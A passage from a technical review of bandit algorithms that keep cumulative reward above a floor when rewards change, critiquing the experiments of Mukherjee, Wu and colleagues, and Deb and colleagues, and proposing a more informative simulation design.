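Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. At α = 0.1, its regret was well above that of ordinary UCB in short runs but only slightly above it in long ones. Having to learn the default arm's mean made fairly little difference. BudgetFirst had to play the default arm for a long time before it could explore. The formula given earlier, without its logarithmic factor, gives 4,000 rounds for this phase at α = 0.1 and the whole run at α = 0.04.

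Wu and colleagues also tested Unbalanced MOSS, Lattimore's algorithm that lets the user set a separate regret limit for each arm. With their settings for α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 143 against the default and 280 against any other arm, up to constant factors. Unbalanced MOSS had a clear advantage over Conservative UCB because it can explore early and has to meet the floor only in the last round. It also requires the default's mean to be known.

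The floor in the second experiment is easy to meet. At α = 0.1 it rises by 0.45 a round, while a learner that played all five arms equally often would earn 0.46 a round on average. Equal play falls short of the floor only when α is below 0.08. Ordinary UCB plays the arms about equally at first and then improves, so it would usually stay above the floor without any safety rule. Most of the regret that Conservative UCB added must therefore have come from its cautious estimate of the budget.

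Wu and colleagues plotted average regret but not the budget. This matters little for Conservative UCB, because their theorem already guarantees with high probability that the reward stays above the floor. Measurements of the budget would have been much more valuable in Mukherjee's tests.

### Mukherjee's four tests

Mukherjee compared Safe Global Restart (SGR) and Safe Local Restart (SLR) with several algorithms that have no floor, including discounted UCB, GLR-UCB and UCB-CPD. GLR-UCB is a version of GLR-klUCB that uses the simpler likelihood ratio test, and UCB-CPD uses the confidence scan. The comparison also included two algorithms with some form of safety rule, Conservative UCB and Unbalanced MOSS.

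| Test | Arms, including the default | Rounds | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global changes | 6 | 8,000 | 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 | SGR about level with GLR-UCB and UCB-CPD, ahead of discounted UCB and Conservative UCB |
| Local changes | 6 | 8,000 | 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 | same ranking |
| MovieLens | 30 films | 8,000 | 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 | SLR ahead of all the others |
| Varying α, local changes | 4 | 1,500 | 500, 1,000, 1,500 | SLR between discounted UCB and GLR-UCB, ahead of Unbalanced MOSS and Conservative UCB |

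In the discussion of the local test, Mukherjee names SGR as the algorithm that did well, but probably means SLR. One figure caption mentions a local test with 30 arms, which appears to be the MovieLens test. In the last test, the third change comes at the end of the run, so only the first two can affect the result.

Mukherjee reports regret in all four tests but doesn't state in the text or captions how many runs each curve averages, how much the runs varied, or how often any algorithm fell below the floor. In the abstract of the conference version, Mukherjee writes that the safe algorithms "match the performance" of those without a floor. Without a run count or a measure of variation, readers can't tell how close that match is.

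### A floor that is hard to break

In the first two tests, α is 0.7, meaning the company is willing to lose 70% of the default ad's revenue, whereas Wu and colleagues' Zonlex could lose only 10%. In the local test the default's mean is always 0.35, so the floor rises by just 0.105 a round. Each default pull adds 0.245 to the budget, enough for two trials of an ad that nobody clicks on. A learner that showed all six ads equally often would meet this floor on average even if the five ads other than the default had means of only 0.056.

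Mukherjee writes that GLR-UCB and UCB-CPD do not satisfy the constraint in these tests. They have no rule that enforces it, but they probably met this floor almost all the time. An algorithm that shows an ad with a mean of 0.6 to one visitor in five, and earns nothing from the rest, still averages 0.12. The first two tests therefore can't show that SGR and SLR are safer than the algorithms they were compared with. It's also unsurprising that a safety rule adds little regret when the floor is so easy to meet.

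In the test with varying α, SLR had high regret when the floor was strict (α close to zero), as Wu and colleagues' results would suggest. Mukherjee reports that it still did better than Conservative UCB. At α = 0, though, default pulls add nothing to the budget, so neither algorithm could explore and the two should have had almost the same regret.

### Why did Conservative UCB never leave the default?

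According to Mukherjee, Conservative UCB always played the default arm in the global and local tests, and its regret grew in proportion to the length of the run. Mukherjee says this is because the algorithm isn't suited to changing rewards, but the rewards don't change in the first 2,000 rounds. Until the first alarm, SGR follows nearly the same rule as Mukherjee's version of Conservative UCB, so if Conservative UCB could not leave the default arm, SGR should have been stuck on it too.

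Wu and colleagues' own budget formula can't produce this behaviour. Its combined term for the default arm is at least zero once the default makes up at least a share 1 − α of all pulls, and the other arms' rewards never count as negative. At α = 0.7, the learner can therefore explore whenever the default's share is at least 30%, and the rule never forces it to play the default much more often than that.

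Mukherjee's version of Conservative UCB instead uses the more cautious Equation 7. In the local test, with δ = 1/8,000 and no noise, it would keep the learner on the default for about 1,600 rounds, or about 2,400 if the program didn't raise negative lower ends to zero. The learner would then try other ads, so even Equation 7 wouldn't keep it on the default for all 8,000 rounds.

Equation 7 would have held back the safe algorithms too. A learner that spends 1,600 of the first 2,000 rounds on the default can't match an unconstrained one unless the default is close to the best arm. The most likely explanation is that the programs used one budget calculation for Conservative UCB and another for SGR and SLR, though only the code could confirm this. If they did, the gap between their results doesn't measure the benefit of detecting changes.

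The other comparisons are also weaker than they look. Unbalanced MOSS needs the default's mean as an input, but in the global test that mean changes three times, so no single value is right throughout. Mukherjee set discounted UCB's discount factor without using the number of changes. With three changes, the usual setting would discount old rewards about 1.7 times as fast.

### The theorems don't cover these runs

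Mukherjee acknowledges that the algorithms did well in the experiments even though the changes were too close together for the theorems. The mismatch is large. The theorem for SGR requires each segment to last at least twice d_g, the upper limit on the detection delay. Suppose every arm's mean moves by 1, the largest possible shift. With five alternatives and 8,000 rounds, B in the delay formula is at least 63, whatever δ is. Even without the default pulls that the floor may require, the formula gives

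d_g = 5 + 4 × 5 × (63 + 63) ≈ 2,500 rounds.

The segments last 2,000 rounds but would have to last about 5,000. Counting the default pulls at α = 0.7 raises the requirement to at least 23,000. A more lenient version of the formula in the appendix still requires 3,000 without counting the default pulls. With more ordinary shifts of 0.4, the main formula requires over 31,000, again without counting the default pulls. In the local test, where the default never changes, no segment could be long enough.

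These formulas give worst-case limits, and real alarms can come much sooner. Suppose the learner has shown one ad 1,500 times when its mean shifts by 0.4. With δ = 1/8,000, the scan raises an alarm after about 350 more pulls, well within a 2,000-round segment. A shift of 0.2 would take more than 5,000 pulls to detect, so the next change would come first. In the test with varying α, where changes come every 500 rounds, the mean of an ad with 400 earlier pulls would have to shift by about 0.44 to raise an alarm before the next change.

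SLR's forced pulls could hardly have helped in the local test. At the rate that Mukherjee suggests, each alternative gets one forced pull every 149 rounds, or about 13 per segment. With 13 observations, the confidence interval extends 1.4 on either side of the average, which is more than the full range of rewards (0 to 1). With intervals this wide, forced pulls alone can't trigger an alarm before the next change.

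SLR may have adapted without its detector. Wide intervals also make the UCB rule return to poor ads often. If the best ad has a mean of 0.6, an ad with a mean of 0.2 would get about 90 pulls in the first segment. If the poor ad's mean then rose to 0.9, each new pull would raise its average by more than it narrowed the interval, so its score would go up and the learner would keep choosing it without ever raising an alarm.

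Mukherjee could have tested whether the restarts helped by running SLR with the detector turned off. Conservative UCB should have served as that control, but it never left the default action. An algorithm's good results are weak evidence that its detector works. For example, MASTER's tests almost never trigger in runs of realistic length.

The runs are short because the number of calculations for the scan grows with the square of T. The earlier example with one change and α = 0.1 needed about 2.7 million rounds to satisfy the theorem. One such run would take over 100,000 times as many calculations as a run of 8,000 rounds. Scanning only at selected times could reduce the number of calculations.

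### The MovieLens test

Mukherjee describes the MovieLens test as a real-world experiment in which none of the modelling assumptions hold. Mukherjee took 128 users and 128 films from a public collection of a million ratings by about 6,000 users, and approximated their ratings with a simpler table that has four groups of users, each with a different favourite film. The 30 arms are films that all of these users had rated. In each segment, the simulation picks a user from a different group, sets the films' mean rewards from that user's preferences, and draws rewards from normal distributions around those means. Mukherjee set the default action's mean reward to 0.35.

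The average preferences therefore come from real people, but the simulation generates the rewards and the times when they change. The means stay constant within each segment and then jump, as the model assumes. The test does relax the assumed spacing of the changes, and its normally distributed rewards can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It can't show how the algorithms cope with the gradual or irregular changes that a real website might see.

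SLR had the lowest regret in this test, which Mukherjee attributes to the films' means being close to one another and to the default's mean. This makes the result weaker evidence of learning. If a learner divides 2,000 rounds equally among 30 films, each film gets about 67 pulls, and SLR's interval still extends about 0.6 on either side of the average, too wide to reliably tell films with similar means apart. Close means also limit how much any choice can lose, so small differences in tuning could have decided the ranking. If α was again 0.7, every film was also far above the floor.

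### A test that measured the floor

Deb and colleagues measured safety directly in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, their study of learning from users' choices between two items. They ran 50 random problem instances of 10,000 rounds each. In every round they calculated a safety ratio: the total score so far of the better item in each pair, divided by the baseline's total score. The floor holds as long as the ratio is at least 1 − α.

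For linear models, the experiments compared MaxInP, which has no floor, with its safe version, MaxInP-BC. For more general models, they compared BT-IGW with BTIGW-BC. The ratios in the table are averages over the 50 instances.

| Models | Required ratio | Low point without a floor | Low point of the safe version | Regret of the safe version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 1.39 times as high |
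| General | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1.014 | 2.69 times as high |

One unconstrained algorithm was below the floor for roughly the first 100 rounds and the other for roughly the first 190, so the floor made a difference in this test. The totals after 10,000 rounds don't show these violations. Always playing the baseline was also safe, but its regret was 3.5 times that of MaxInP-BC and 2.47 times that of BTIGW-BC.

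Deb and colleagues repeated the comparison with other values of α and other problem sizes. The safe algorithms had no violations in any setting, by the measure they used. When the floor was loose, at α = 0.05 or more in the general case, BTIGW-BC had no more regret than BT-IGW. A test with a loose floor can therefore show no added regret from safety even when a tighter floor would add some, which is a reason to be cautious about Mukherjee's results at α = 0.7.

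Deb and colleagues average the ratio over all instances before comparing it with the required ratio. If the ratio were 0.90 in five instances and 1.00 in the other 45, the average would be 0.99, and a test with a required ratio of 0.95 would record no violation. The safe algorithms in these tests also don't have the guarantee that the theorems give. Deb and colleagues tuned them for low regret on separate instances, and in the linear test this made the confidence margins 20 times narrower than the theory requires. They say that the safety they report is empirical.

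The learner also knew the baseline's score in every round, and the rule that determines users' preferences never changed. The results therefore provide no evidence about the interval between a change and its detection. They do show that measuring the floor in every round is practical.

### Replications and use in practice

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Mukherjee's simulations or any other test of a cumulative reward floor with changing rewards. Mukherjee says the code is in the paper's supplementary material, but no public repository seems to exist. The questions about Conservative UCB have therefore gone unanswered since 2022.

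The papers by Wu and colleagues, Mukherjee, and Deb and colleagues don't report any use on live customers. Companies could be using such algorithms without publishing anything about them, but there is no public record of how one performs when live customers' tastes change.

### A more informative test

The most useful simulation would start with the case that looks most dangerous in theory, in which the default ad improves while the displayed ad stays the same. In the earlier example of this case, SLR ends a 10,000-round run about 2,100 clicks below the floor. That calculation left out noise, but the predicted shortfall is so large that a few dozen runs should confirm or refute it. In a second case, the displayed ad's mean would drop after only a few hundred pulls.

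For each run, the experimenter should record the lowest true budget and the number of rounds below the floor, then report how many runs ever fell below it. Rare failures take many runs to rule out. If none of 50 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 4,000 runs, the number Wu and colleagues used, that limit falls below 0.1%.

A comparison with conservative UCB, using Wu and colleagues' formula and no detector, would show what the restarts add. A version that restarts at the exact moment of each change would show how much reward is lost to detection delay, and one given the true budget would show how much is lost to cautious estimates. Garcelon and colleagues' less cautious budget test, adapted to separate arms, would be a stronger comparator than the original. The experiments should test all of them with several values of α, from 0.3 down to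 0.01, and segments of very different lengths.

The experimenter should also report alarms and detection delays for each change, so that a reader can tell whether a learner recovered because it detected the change or because it was still exploring. Huang and colleagues examined both the regret of their procedures and how well the procedures detected changes.

A test on recorded data would need a log of real visitors over time, in which the company had chosen ads at random. The default ad would have to appear throughout the log, since the floor depends on what that ad would have earned. If the company had shown the default to one visitor in six, about 1,700 of every 10,000 visitors would have seen it. That is enough to estimate its click rate to within about 0.024, so the experimenter could calculate the floor even as the default's popularity changed.
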